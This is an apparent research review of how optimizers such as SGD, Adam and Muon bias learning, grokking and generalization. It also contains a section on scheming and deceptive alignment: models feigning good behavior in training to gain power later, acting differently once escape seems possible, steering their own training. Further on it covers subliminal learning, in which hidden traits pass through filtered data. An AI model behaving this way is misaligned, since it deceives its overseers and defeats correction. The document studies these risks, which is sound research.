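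Finite steps alone do not change the order in which the components are learned. While the weights are small, each gradient descent step multiplies them by about 1 + ηs. With η = 0.2, which is stable for both components, the weights grow a thousandfold in about 12 steps for s = 4 and 38 steps for s = 1. The weaker component takes about 3.2 times as long as the stronger one, whereas under gradient flow it would take 4 times as long.

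### The same network under Muon

Muon equalizes the singular values of each update, which removes the advantage of strong components. In the simplified network, a and b then both grow at speed 1 until the component is finished, so starting from zero

u = min(t², s)

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) study spectral gradient flow, the small-step limit of Muon without momentum. They prove that every component grows at the same rate and that a component of strength s finishes at time √s, so the weakest finishes first. They credit the result largely to earlier work on Muon and imbalanced data.

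The table shows how much of each component the network has learned. Time is not comparable between the two flows, so only the order of learning within each flow is meaningful.

| Flow | Time | Strong component (s = 4) | Weak component (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2 | 69% | 0.005% |
| Gradient flow | 3 | 100% | 0.04% |
| Gradient flow | 7 | 100% | 55% |
| Gradient flow | 10 | 100% | 100% |
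| Spectral flow | 0.5 | 6% | 25% |
| Spectral flow | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| Spectral flow | 2 | 100% | 100% |

Shrinking the learning rate doesn't restore the stages, because the flow that Muon approaches as the learning rate shrinks doesn't have them either. With finite steps, the weights also keep jumping back and forth across the solution, as they do under sign descent. Dragutinović and colleagues found that momentum did not stop these jumps.

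Adam is harder to analyze because it rescales individual weights, which can mix the components. In a diagonal linear network, where each component has its own pair of weights, sign descent (a simplified form of Adam) has exactly the same dynamics as the spectral method. At least in that case, sign descent doesn't learn the components in stages either.

Dragutinović and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. In a simplified linear attention layer, gradient flow learns one head at a time, while spectral flow trains all of them together. With equal starting weights and long inputs, a head that handles a direction of variance λ starts learning after a time of about 1/λ² under gradient flow, but finishes in time λ^(−1/3) under spectral flow. Raising λ from 1 to 4 makes a head 16 times faster under gradient flow and only 1.6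 times faster under spectral flow. In this model, the head with the larger variance still finishes first under spectral flow because its weights need to grow less. So "weakest first" is not a general rule for Muon, although heads or features learn in parallel in both models.

### Three tasks on which SGD did better

To test whether the linear theory carries over, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with one bright pixel added to each image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so the network could identify the digit from either the handwriting or the pixel. They then tested the network on images without the pixel and images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

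With SGD, accuracy on images without the pixel stayed close to ordinary test accuracy for much longer than it did with Muon. By the end of training, the SGD network mostly followed the handwriting when the two cues disagreed, whereas the Muon network relied more on the pixel. The SGD network still favored the handwriting when the runs were extended from 10 to 100 epochs. A linear classifier could recover either cue perfectly from the last hidden layer of both networks, so both had learned to detect the two cues but weighted them differently.

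SGD relied on the handwriting first, although most people would call the single pixel the simpler cue. This is probably because handwriting changes many pixels at once and so has a stronger overall link to the label. Using simplicity bias to predict a model's behavior requires knowing which patterns are strong in its training data, and human judgments of simplicity may be a poor guide to that.

The routing task tests whether a network finds structure that several problems share. It has seven input domains, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output domains. Each number has the same correct output in every pairing of input and output domains. A linear network with a shared 64 × 64 hidden layer was trained on 14 of the 49 pairings. Under SGD, the network learned a hidden layer of approximately rank 4, which is all the task requires, and gave correct answers on the unseen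 pairings. Under spectral descent, it also fit the training data perfectly, but it memorized the pairings separately and did poorly on the rest.

SGD succeeds here because gradients differ in size. Every pairing contributes to the gradient of a shared representation, so under gradient descent that representation grows exponentially faster than one used for a single pairing. Spectral descent equalizes the growth rates, so which representation dominates depends on other factors, such as the random starting weights.

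In the last task, a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer learned to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in equal skips, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The models were trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on a skip of −2. After 40,000 steps, the SGD model predicted the new skip almost as well as the skip of 2 it had trained on, while the Muon model predicted it poorly.

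SGD's advantage in this transformer experiment vanished when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced squared loss with cross-entropy, added normalization, added the fully connected layers that normally follow attention, or reduced the rank of the heads. Language models usually have the first three features. Most are also trained with Adam or AdamW, which also failed on the unseen skip and so did not find the shared rule. The experiment shows that an optimizer can determine whether a transformer generalizes, but it gives little reason to expect SGD to do better on a full-scale language model.

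### Evidence that Adam and Muon learn better features

Simplicity bias can also lead a network to ignore useful information. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data with several features, each sufficient to predict the label. The networks used only the simplest feature. Scrambling all the complex features left their classification perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. The paper reports this pattern across architectures and optimizers.

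Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rich and the Simple* that the optimizer affects the strength of the bias. They analyzed a two-layer ReLU network on data in which one class forms a cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. Gradient flow turns every neuron toward the horizontal axis, so the network separates the classes with a straight line and ignores height. Sign descent moves both coordinates of a neuron's weights by equal amounts, which points some neurons along the diagonals and bends the boundary toward the best possible one. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed output weights. With finite data and ordinary Adam, the boundary still bent, but test accuracy improved by only 0.32 percentage points.

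The gap was much larger when Vasudeva and colleagues gave networks a misleading shortcut. In one task, images of the digit 0 had a red patch and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. A network trained with Adam scored 86% when the colors were swapped at test time, and one trained with SGD scored 66.6%. In another task, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photo of a car or truck. The photo always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. Accuracy on the hardest combination of digit and photo was 14% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD. Adam reduced the dependence on the digit, but 14% is far below chance for two classes. Retraining only the last layer raised the scores to 85% and 71%, so even the SGD network had learned a good deal about the photos that its original last layer did not use.

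Muon did well in larger and more ordinary training runs. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and two GPT-2 language models, the larger with 354 million weights, and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer. For all four models, Muon had the best average performance on corrupted images or text with typing errors, although SGD was slightly better on some kinds of image corruption in the convolutional network. Muon's features also matched or beat those from the other optimizers on four new image-classification tasks, and its language models had lower loss after fine-tuning on three instruction datasets.

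At the final layer of a vision transformer, the correct class's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) exceeded that of the highest-scoring wrong class by 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. Ruan and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the hidden states, which estimates how many directions they span. Averaged over layers, it was 6.88 for Muon, 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam. They prove a similar advantage for Muon in a one-layer model, for flows with infinitesimal steps and no momentum.

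The experiments gave every optimizer the same training budget instead of stopping each at the same loss. Muon usually trains faster, so part of its advantage may come from having made more progress. The theorem on margins compares optimizers at equal loss, but only in the one-layer model.

### Strong and weak shortcuts

Differences in the strength of spurious features, which predict the label in training but not elsewhere, explain much of the disagreement about them. Gradient descent learns the stronger feature first, so if the spurious feature is weaker than the useful one, the model can stay largely free of it for a long time. An optimizer that learns both together does worse than SGD in that case, but better when the spurious feature is stronger.

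Dragutinović and colleagues tested this by varying the brightness of the pixel. On images without the pixel, SGD was more accurate if the pixel had been dim during training, and Muon was more accurate if it had been bright. A similar reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. The colored patches and clear digits in the experiments of Vasudeva and colleagues were probably strong shortcuts, which would explain why Adam beat SGD there.

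Shortcut strength does not explain the results on effective rank. Dragutinović and colleagues treat a high rank in the routing task as a sign of memorization, while Ruan and colleagues treat it as a sign of richer features. Both can be right, because the routing task needs only four directions, while classifying a thousand kinds of object benefits from many. The tests also measured different abilities, recognizing blurred photographs and applying a shared rule to new combinations of inputs, so Muon could improve one and harm the other.

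### Sudden late generalization

Sometimes a network fits its training data early and learns the general rule much later, which researchers call grokking. The usual examples are small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Grokking is hard to reconcile with the claim that simple behavior comes first, since the network memorizes a table of answers before it learns the short rule that generates them. It also complicates monitoring, because a near-perfect training score doesn't reveal that the network's behavior on new inputs is about to change.

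In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) linked the timing of grokking to an instability in adaptive optimizers. They trained a transformer with about 450,000 weights on modular division, using Adam without weight decay. Its training accuracy was high by about step 300, but its validation accuracy began to improve only after 100,000 steps.

During that time, the network repeatedly went through a cycle in which the last layer's weights grew rapidly while the internal features barely changed. Then the loss spiked, the weights stopped growing, and the features changed quickly. Thilak and colleagues call each cycle a slingshot, and without explicit regularization they saw grokking almost exclusively at the start of one. Slingshots occurred with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with SGD or Adagrad, another adaptive optimizer. Unlike catapults at initialization, slingshots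 occur late in training and repeat.

Their proposed explanation resembles the adaptive edge of stability. When the loss is tiny, so are the gradients, and the constant ε in Adam's divisor starts to matter. They show that a simplified Adam is guaranteed to converge on a quadratic loss if the curvature is below 2ε/η. At η = 0.001, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ increases this limit from 0.00002 to 0.02. In the experiments, larger values of ε led to fewer slingshots and later grokking. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 steps.

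This shows that Adam's ε, which many people leave at its default, can determine whether a network generalizes within a given number of training steps. It doesn't prove that slingshots cause grokking, because a larger ε also shrinks Adam's steps when gradients are small, and that alone could delay generalization.

Muon often changes the timing too. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) reports that validation accuracy reached 95% after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) separates the effects of Muon's orthogonalization, which equalizes the singular values, and its scale factor, which depends on the shape of the matrix. The table gives averages over five runs on modular addition.

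| Optimizer | Step at which accuracy first reached 95% | Step after which it stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalization only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Scale factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

Orthogonalization therefore accounts for the speedup on this task. On modular subtraction, however, Muon was slower, taking 8,925 steps to AdamW's 5,850. On addition, AdamW's number embeddings (the vectors that represent the numbers) concentrated on a few frequencies, while Muon's spread over nearly all of them. An interpretability tool designed to detect the AdamW solution as it forms might miss the Muon one.

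The stability of Muon's solution in the table may not be typical. In four separate runs at the same learning rate, Wang found that Muon did not stay above 95% until step 4,744 on average. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports that test accuracy later fell in all nine Muon configurations tested, and in four of the seven AdamW configurations that had grokked. Over five runs at selected settings, the median grokking step was 5,400 for Muon, with a range of 100 steps, and 8,300 for AdamW, with a range of 7,700. In this setup, the ability appeared at a more predictable time under Muon but was less likely to last.

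### What survives a change of optimizer

The best candidate for a rule that holds across optimizers is that models learn the components of a task before the composite task. A model that cannot translate a word will rarely be able to translate it and put it in capitals, whichever optimizer trained it. Liu and colleagues found that 54 of 76 composite tasks emerged no earlier than either of their components. Of the 22 exceptions, 19 emerged before one component and 3 before both.

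The order in which models learn abilities that do not depend on one another is less certain. The explanation based on waits proportional to 1/s fails for Muon, and probably for Adam, yet Liu and colleagues found a consistent order in models trained with Adam variants. Something else may produce that order, such as how often each skill is useful in the training text or how much computation it requires. If so, the order could persist under Muon. A direct test would train the same model on the same data with AdamW and Muon, then compare the orders in which tasks pass a fixed threshold. A correlation near 0.81 between the two orders would suggest that the optimizer matters little, while a much lower one would mean that developers need a separate schedule for each optimizer.

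The agreement between models also depends on the choice of threshold. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a certain fraction of a model's own best score. They also reconstructed a composite task's accuracy curve without testing the model on that task, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation on average. But the method uses the model's scores on other tasks at the same checkpoint, so it can estimate accuracy on an untested task but does not forecast a later ability.

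Without the stages, some abilities could be easier to notice early. In the example with strengths 4 and 1, the weak component under gradient flow stays below 1% for half of the time it takes to reach 99%. Under spectral flow, it passes 1% after a tenth of that time and then rises steadily. If real abilities behaved this way, developers using Muon would have less reason to trust a fixed order but more time to observe each ability while it was still weak.

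## The claim that training favors some goals over others

A model can earn high reward in training because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has other goals and behaving well helps it achieve them later. If two such models behave identically in training, they earn the same reward, and which one training produces depends on the implicit bias of the training process. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation, and is trained with standard methods.

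### Counting the possible goals

According to the counting argument, training should probably produce a schemer, because more of the goals that would earn high reward belong to schemers than to other models. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do well, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, provided that scheming works as a strategy.

This argument assumes that the optimizer chooses fairly evenly among the goals, which Carlsmith doubts. Even if schemer goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, a process that halved the options at each step would need only 100 extra steps to overcome the difference. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming justify giving it substantial probability unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it.

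Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. For example, a network can learn four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though nearly every function that fits those 992 answers gets the others wrong. They also doubt that a network has a separate "goal slot" that training could fill with any goal, and they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

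Defenders of the argument answer that one should count settings of the weights, or programs, instead of functions. Simple functions can be implemented by many more settings, so the corrected count predicts generalization and could still favor schemers with simple goals. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, a critic asked what counting still adds once simplicity determines the weighting.

A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how the chord is chosen. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any sampling method. The author replied that most possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse wouldn't produce legs either, yet a selection process can reliably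 produce legs.

The optimizer affects which solution a neural network reaches in training. Evidence that large steps, noise and adaptive scaling each bias training toward some solutions therefore weakens the strict version of the argument, which requires all the candidates to be equally likely. It doesn't weaken the hazy version, because nobody knows which goals these biases favor.

### Whether schemers are simpler

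In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) considers both low path dependence, where similar training runs all end at essentially the same simple solution, and high path dependence, where the result depends on the route a particular run takes.

In the first picture, Hubinger splits a model into knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning and a goal. Any capable model needs the first two, so models differ only in the complexity of their goals. A model that shares its developers' aims must encode those aims, or at least a reliable pointer to them. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal and work out what the developers want from its knowledge of the world. Its advantage therefore grows with the complexity of the developers' aims. But the schemer is slower, because it has to reason from its own goal to good behavior. Carlsmith guesses that this slowness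 outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, partly because every capable model already represents concepts such as honesty.

The argument also depends on training favoring simple models. Carlsmith's favorite reason to expect this is that a goal that takes up fewer weights leaves more for other tasks, which raises reward. That reason hardly depends on the optimizer, but others do. Minibatch noise can remove neurons through stochastic collapse, and large steps rule out some functions that bend sharply, so both can strengthen a bias toward simplicity. Muon can weaken that bias by learning many features at once.

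However, these are different kinds of simplicity, and none of them is the length of a goal. Even flatness, the easiest to measure, is hard to compare across optimizers. Čović and colleagues found that flatter solutions had a smaller gap between training and test performance among runs of the same optimizer, but not across different optimizers. With a fixed learning rate, Muon's solutions had an average rescaled sharpness of 0.82, against 2.06 for SGD and 1.93 for Adam. With a learning-rate schedule, the order reversed, with Muon at 0.71, SGD at 0.32 and Adam at 0.56. The average performance gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.08 in both settings.

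Belrose and Pope draw the opposite conclusion from a different bias. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the input changes, while a schemer must suddenly change its behavior when it notices a chance to escape. But in a 2022 review of research on SGD's biases, Pope had noted that changing the activation function can remove this tendency and still leave networks that work well on some tasks. He also noted a difficulty for both sides: it is hard to translate a mathematical bias of this kind into a bias for or against deception.

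### Whether the path matters

In Hubinger's account of training under high path dependence, a model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. It then learns enough about the world to understand its own training. At that point, it knows more about what the developers want than its goals lead it to act on.

Gradient descent could correct a model's flawed goals one detail at a time. Or it could make one of the existing goals long-term, after which the model would behave well as a strategy for achieving that goal and immediately use everything it knew to do so. Hubinger argues that the second route is shorter and improves performance faster. After that change, the model's particular goal no longer affects its performance, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change again.

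Carlsmith discusses a similar argument and describes the "nearest" change as roughly the one in the direction of steepest improvement. That direction depends on the optimizer. Suppose a model could improve through one weight with a slope of 1 or through 100 other weights with slopes of 0.05. For a small gradient descent step, the improvement from each weight is proportional to its squared slope, so 80% comes from the single weight. For sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, the improvement is proportional to the absolute slope, so 83% comes from the other 100. A goal change that requires small adjustments to many weights could therefore be slow under SGD and fast under Adam. Adam's adaptive scaling can strengthen or weaken the argument, depending on which weights would have to change for the model to become a schemer.

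Noise weakens the claim that a schemer's goal then stays fixed. In the two-weight network, noisy labels keep the weights moving along the curve of solutions, and a schemer's goal might drift in the same way. Carlsmith also raises this possibility, without tying it to a particular optimizer. Large steps could also move the goal if the schemer sat at a minimum with sharpness above 2/η. Both points are extrapolations from small models rather than observations of goals.

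The evidence on path dependence is mixed. As evidence for it, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and reinforcement learning runs that succeeded or failed by chance. The evidence against it includes grokking, where networks eventually find the exact rule, and experiments that compare SGD with random sampling. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence. Carlsmith guessed that the path matters and considered scheming more likely if it does.

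Carlsmith also points out that "path dependence" combines several questions, including whether a new random start changes the result and whether a slightly different training setup does. The answers can differ, as with a linear classifier on separable data, where gradient descent approaches the same direction from any start but Adam approaches a different direction from gradient descent. Consistent results across random seeds therefore don't show that the optimizer doesn't matter. Grokking is also weaker evidence of convergence than it seemed in 2022, because AdamW and Muon can both learn modular addition but represent the numbers differently.

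### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Suppose someone kept drawing random initial weights, without any training, until a network fit all the training data. The functions found this way follow the Bayesian posterior. If SGD picked functions with about the same probabilities, the path training takes would hardly matter, and one could use random networks alone to estimate the odds that training produces a schemer.

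Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on small networks. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers a million times to sort 10,000 handwritten digits into odd and even. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated each possible list of 100 answers as one function, which gives about 10³⁰ functions that fit the training data, and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width.

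A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for a given function were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The table shows how much of each distribution's probability was on functions that both methods found, and it includes two harder comparisons.

| Comparison | Share of the theory's probability | Share of the trained networks' probability |
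|---|---|---|
| Posterior and SGD | 99.96% | 97.7% |
| Infinitely wide network with infinitesimal steps, and SGD | 100% | 65.8% |
| Posterior and trained networks, with 20% of training labels randomized | 99.3% | 24.3% |

The second row is the closest this experiment comes to testing gradient flow. The flow missed about a third of what SGD found, and Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitesimal learning rate was responsible. If so, finite steps bring training closer to the posterior and strengthen the claim, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of step size and width.

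In the third row, the random labels made the posterior's bias toward low-error functions much weaker, and the trained networks often chose functions with low posterior probability. The networks' average error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues attribute the good match in the first row to enormous differences in probability between functions, which outweigh the effects of the optimizer. The optimizer has more influence where several solutions are about equally probable. It is unclear which case applies to goals.

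The choice of optimizer also affected results on the ordinary digits. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSProp and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. With squared loss, larger batches lowered the error instead. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is fair when the question is why networks generalize at all, but for scheming, a factor of ten could be the difference between a 2% and a 20% chance. The 100 test images also came from the same source as the training data, while a schemer would differ from an honest model mainly in situations that training and ordinary tests don't include.

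### Tests that change the optimizer

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu et al., 2025) argues that researchers should choose optimizers partly for the kind of solution they produce, not just for speed. Evidence that the choice matters has grown since then and now covers Muon.

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast the volatility of large American stocks. The average error did not differ by a statistically detectable amount in 59 of 66 comparisons between setups. They then gave each pair of optimizers the same starting weights and the same order of data. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating the training with either optimizer did. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the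 typical forecast error, while the models' error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of it. The models also led to quite different amounts of trading when used to rank stocks by volatility.

The exception was the comparison between Adam and Muon on a transformer, the closest of the twelve to current language models. Stock volatility is also so noisy that simple linear models forecast it about as well as the networks did, which means many different functions fit almost equally well. Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer, so the differences reflect whole training setups and not just the update rules.

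Results elsewhere also depend on the setting. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) replaced Adam with Muon in three networks that classify 3D shapes, and accuracy improved in all three on both clean and corrupted data. On molecular data, Muon improved most but not all predictions.

These tests measured forecasts and classifications. They show that models with equal scores can still differ because of the optimizer, but they do not show that the optimizer changes a model's goals. A more direct test would train models with several optimizers in an environment where two goals earn the same reward, then place them where the goals call for different actions and see which goal each model pursues.

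### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian inference, gives simplicity a precise meaning. It applies to models where many weight settings produce the same function. The minima of such models are degenerate, meaning that in some directions away from a minimum the loss rises unusually slowly or not at all.

Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, where λ is the learning coefficient. With one weight w and loss w², the allowed range of w is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A lower λ means a more degenerate minimum, with a larger volume of low-loss weights around it. The local learning coefficient is λ near the weights that training reached.

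With n training examples, the posterior weighs each setting by about exp(−nL). Adding this up around a minimum with loss L₀ and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy, which is approximately

nL₀ + λ ln n

The posterior concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy, so greater degeneracy can offset lower accuracy. Suppose one region has a loss that is 0.01 higher than another's but a λ that is 5 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to its free energy and the lower λ subtracts 35, so the posterior concentrates there. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 100 and the lower λ subtracts 46, so the posterior concentrates in the more accurate region.

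If two goals fit the training data equally well, the odds between them depend only on λ. With a million examples, lowering a goal's λ by 1 multiplies its odds by a million. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the solutions that the posterior favors also generalize best, with an average error on new data of λ/n after n examples. Comparing λ for an honest model and a schemer would therefore be a powerful way to predict which one a Bayesian learner would choose.

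Researchers have estimated the local coefficient during ordinary training. *Math for AI safety* describes sudden jumps in the estimate as a network forms new internal structure. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites studies of small networks, including transformers, in which changes in the coefficient accompanied qualitative changes in behavior. Researchers estimate the coefficient by starting from the trained weights and running gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step, which explores the surrounding region. The estimate applies to those weights regardless of which optimizer produced them. Using it to predict where training will go next requires assuming that the optimizer behaves like the posterior.

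In a two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², every minimum has the same learning coefficient, λ = 1/2, because the loss rises across the curve of solutions but not along it. The minima differ in sharpness, though, and gradient descent with a finite step size η cannot stay at those whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. The learning coefficient therefore doesn't indicate which minima gradient descent can settle on.

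Gradient noise causes a separate problem. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that SGD would sample from a posterior if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and constant over time. Real gradient noise varies with both direction and time. Even if it didn't, the steps would have to be small, because finite steps enlarge SGD's fluctuations most in steep directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to tune SGD to approximate a posterior near an optimum. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) objects that this approach needs quadratic minima, which degenerate networks don't have.

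*You Are What You Eat* (2025) concedes that SGD does not necessarily find the weights most probable under the posterior, but argues that the theory has still been a useful guide to how internal structure develops. *Math for AI safety* adds that researchers have derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. However, a shared derivation doesn't limit how large the approximation errors can be.

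The theory's prediction has better support for an optimizer with artificial noise. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that gradient descent with added Gaussian noise is pulled toward more degenerate solutions, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near them. Adaptive scaling probably weakens the prediction, because Adam and Muon approach flows that don't follow the gradient of the loss, and adding noise to such a flow doesn't generally produce the posterior.

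### Drift toward regions with less noise

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed that the noise in SGD itself biases training. A grain of pollen in unevenly heated water moves faster through the hot parts, so it spends more time in the cold ones. Similarly, SGD should spend more time where the gradients of different examples agree, because the noise is smaller there.

The SDE model makes this precise. For a single weight w, let C(w) be the variance of one example's gradient, B the batch size and p the distribution of w over many runs. Then D = ηC/(2B) measures how fast the noise spreads the runs out, and p changes at the rate

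dp/ds = d/dw [(L′ + D′)p + D·dp/dw]

The slope of the noise, D′, appears next to the slope of the loss, L′, so the runs move as if they were descending both.

A commenter doubted that particles always gather where they move more slowly. Air molecules take a long time to leave the gaps in a pile of rocks, but the air there is no denser than in the rest of the room. The commenter suspected that it matters whether one measures the noise at the start or the end of a random step. Wentworth answered with a random walk on a line, where the walker is equally likely to go left or right but waits longer at some points, and so spends more time there. SGD fits this case because it computes each batch gradient before it moves. The drift describes where runs spend their time, though, and without a slope in the loss their average position doesn't move.

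The commenter also asked for experimental evidence, and Wentworth had none. It is unclear what kinds of model have low gradient noise. Wentworth suspected that they are modular, with parts that match the structure of their environment. Another commenter noted that a model trying to control its own training might make its gradient the same on every example, which would put it in a low-noise region. Neither idea settles whether low-noise regions contain more schemers. These regions aren't necessarily flat either, since SGD with uneven label noise can move toward sharper minima.

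The drift is proportional to η/B, so it grows with larger steps or smaller batches and disappears as the steps shrink. Adaptive scaling should mostly remove it. When noise dominates the gradient, the random part of each Adam step is about η everywhere, so the slope D′ is close to zero. Muon also keeps the size of its updates nearly constant. Experiments would have to confirm this inference from the update rules. The argument is therefore strongest for SGD with small batches, but developers train most large language models with adaptive optimizers.

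## Fine-tuning: hidden traits, lost safety training and mismatched optimizers

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on far less data than pretraining, and it tends to change the weights only slightly. For such small changes the loss is nearly linear in the weights, so first-order theory should work better here than anywhere else in training. To first order, a step d changes any loss L by ∇L·d. This formula also predicts side effects, since L can be the loss on a task that isn't in the fine-tuning data. But d depends on the optimizer, so a wrong assumption about the optimizer can make the prediction wrong.

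### Why imitation can transfer a hidden trait

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that hinted at owls, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. A model trained on another model's outputs could inherit misaligned behavior in the same way, even if none of those outputs are misaligned.

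They also proved a theorem about gradient descent. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes a small enough step that lowers some loss L_T. If the student then takes a small enough step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot raise L_T, to first order.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the argument with the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of the imitated outputs with respect to the weights. If the teacher has moved by Δ, its outputs have changed by about JΔ. With squared error as the imitation loss, the student's step is

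d = η_S JᵀJΔ

where η_S is the student's learning rate. The teacher's own step was Δ = −η_T∇L_T, so ∇L_T = −Δ/η_T, and the student's step changes the teacher's loss by about

∇L_T·d = −(η_S/η_T)‖JΔ‖²

This is never positive. It is zero only if the teacher's movement leaves no first-order trace in the imitated outputs.

Adding the second-order term gives a meaning to "small enough". Let B be the largest curvature of L_T, and S the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which is the sharpness of the imitation loss when the outputs are linear in the weights. The student's step then lowers L_T whenever JΔ is not zero and

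(η_T B)(η_S S) < 2

Each factor is a learning rate times a curvature, the same quantity that decides whether gradient descent is stable.

The theorem gives the direction of the side effect but not its size, and its guarantee depends on the optimizer. In an example with two weights, w₁ and w₂, the teacher's gradient descent step moves them along (1, −2). The student imitates a single output, 3w₁ + w₂, which the teacher's step has raised. Gradient descent moves the student along (3, 1), which lowers the teacher's loss, but sign descent moves it along (1, 1), which raises the teacher's loss at every small learning rate. The guarantee holds again if both models rescale their gradients by the same fixed factors, but Adam computes these factors from each model's own gradients, so they can differ.

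### Whether the alignment lasts

After its first step, the student is no longer at the point where the proof applies. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied the later steps in a small classifier of handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on the digit outputs only. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, its accuracy on real digits averaged 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

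The imitation gradient and the gradient of the digit task agreed on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights, about 270,000, would typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The overlap is therefore tiny but larger than chance, and its sign is mostly the same. When Kitkana and Arora removed the agreeing part from each imitation gradient, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but it matched the extra outputs as well as before. They trained with Adam, so the overlap is not exactly the first-order change in the digit loss, but the intervention is good evidence that the student's ability to classify digits came from it.

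Liminal training is a defense that penalizes the student early in training for departing from the original model's outputs. It weakened the alignment in the first epoch, but the final accuracy fell only to 49%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain how such a weak overlap can add up. They split the effect of an imitation step on one digit image into three parts. The first comes from the teacher's training on that image and has the squared form of the one-step proof, so it never hurts. The other two come from changes in the Jacobian as the networks' weights change and from the teacher's training on other images. These two can outweigh the helpful part on any single step, but Li and colleagues argue that they average out over many steps while the helpful part accumulates, though they assume this averaging without proving it. In their classifier, a student that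 shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, and one with different starting weights reached 9.5%. Training only the layers that the two sets of outputs share still gave 73%.

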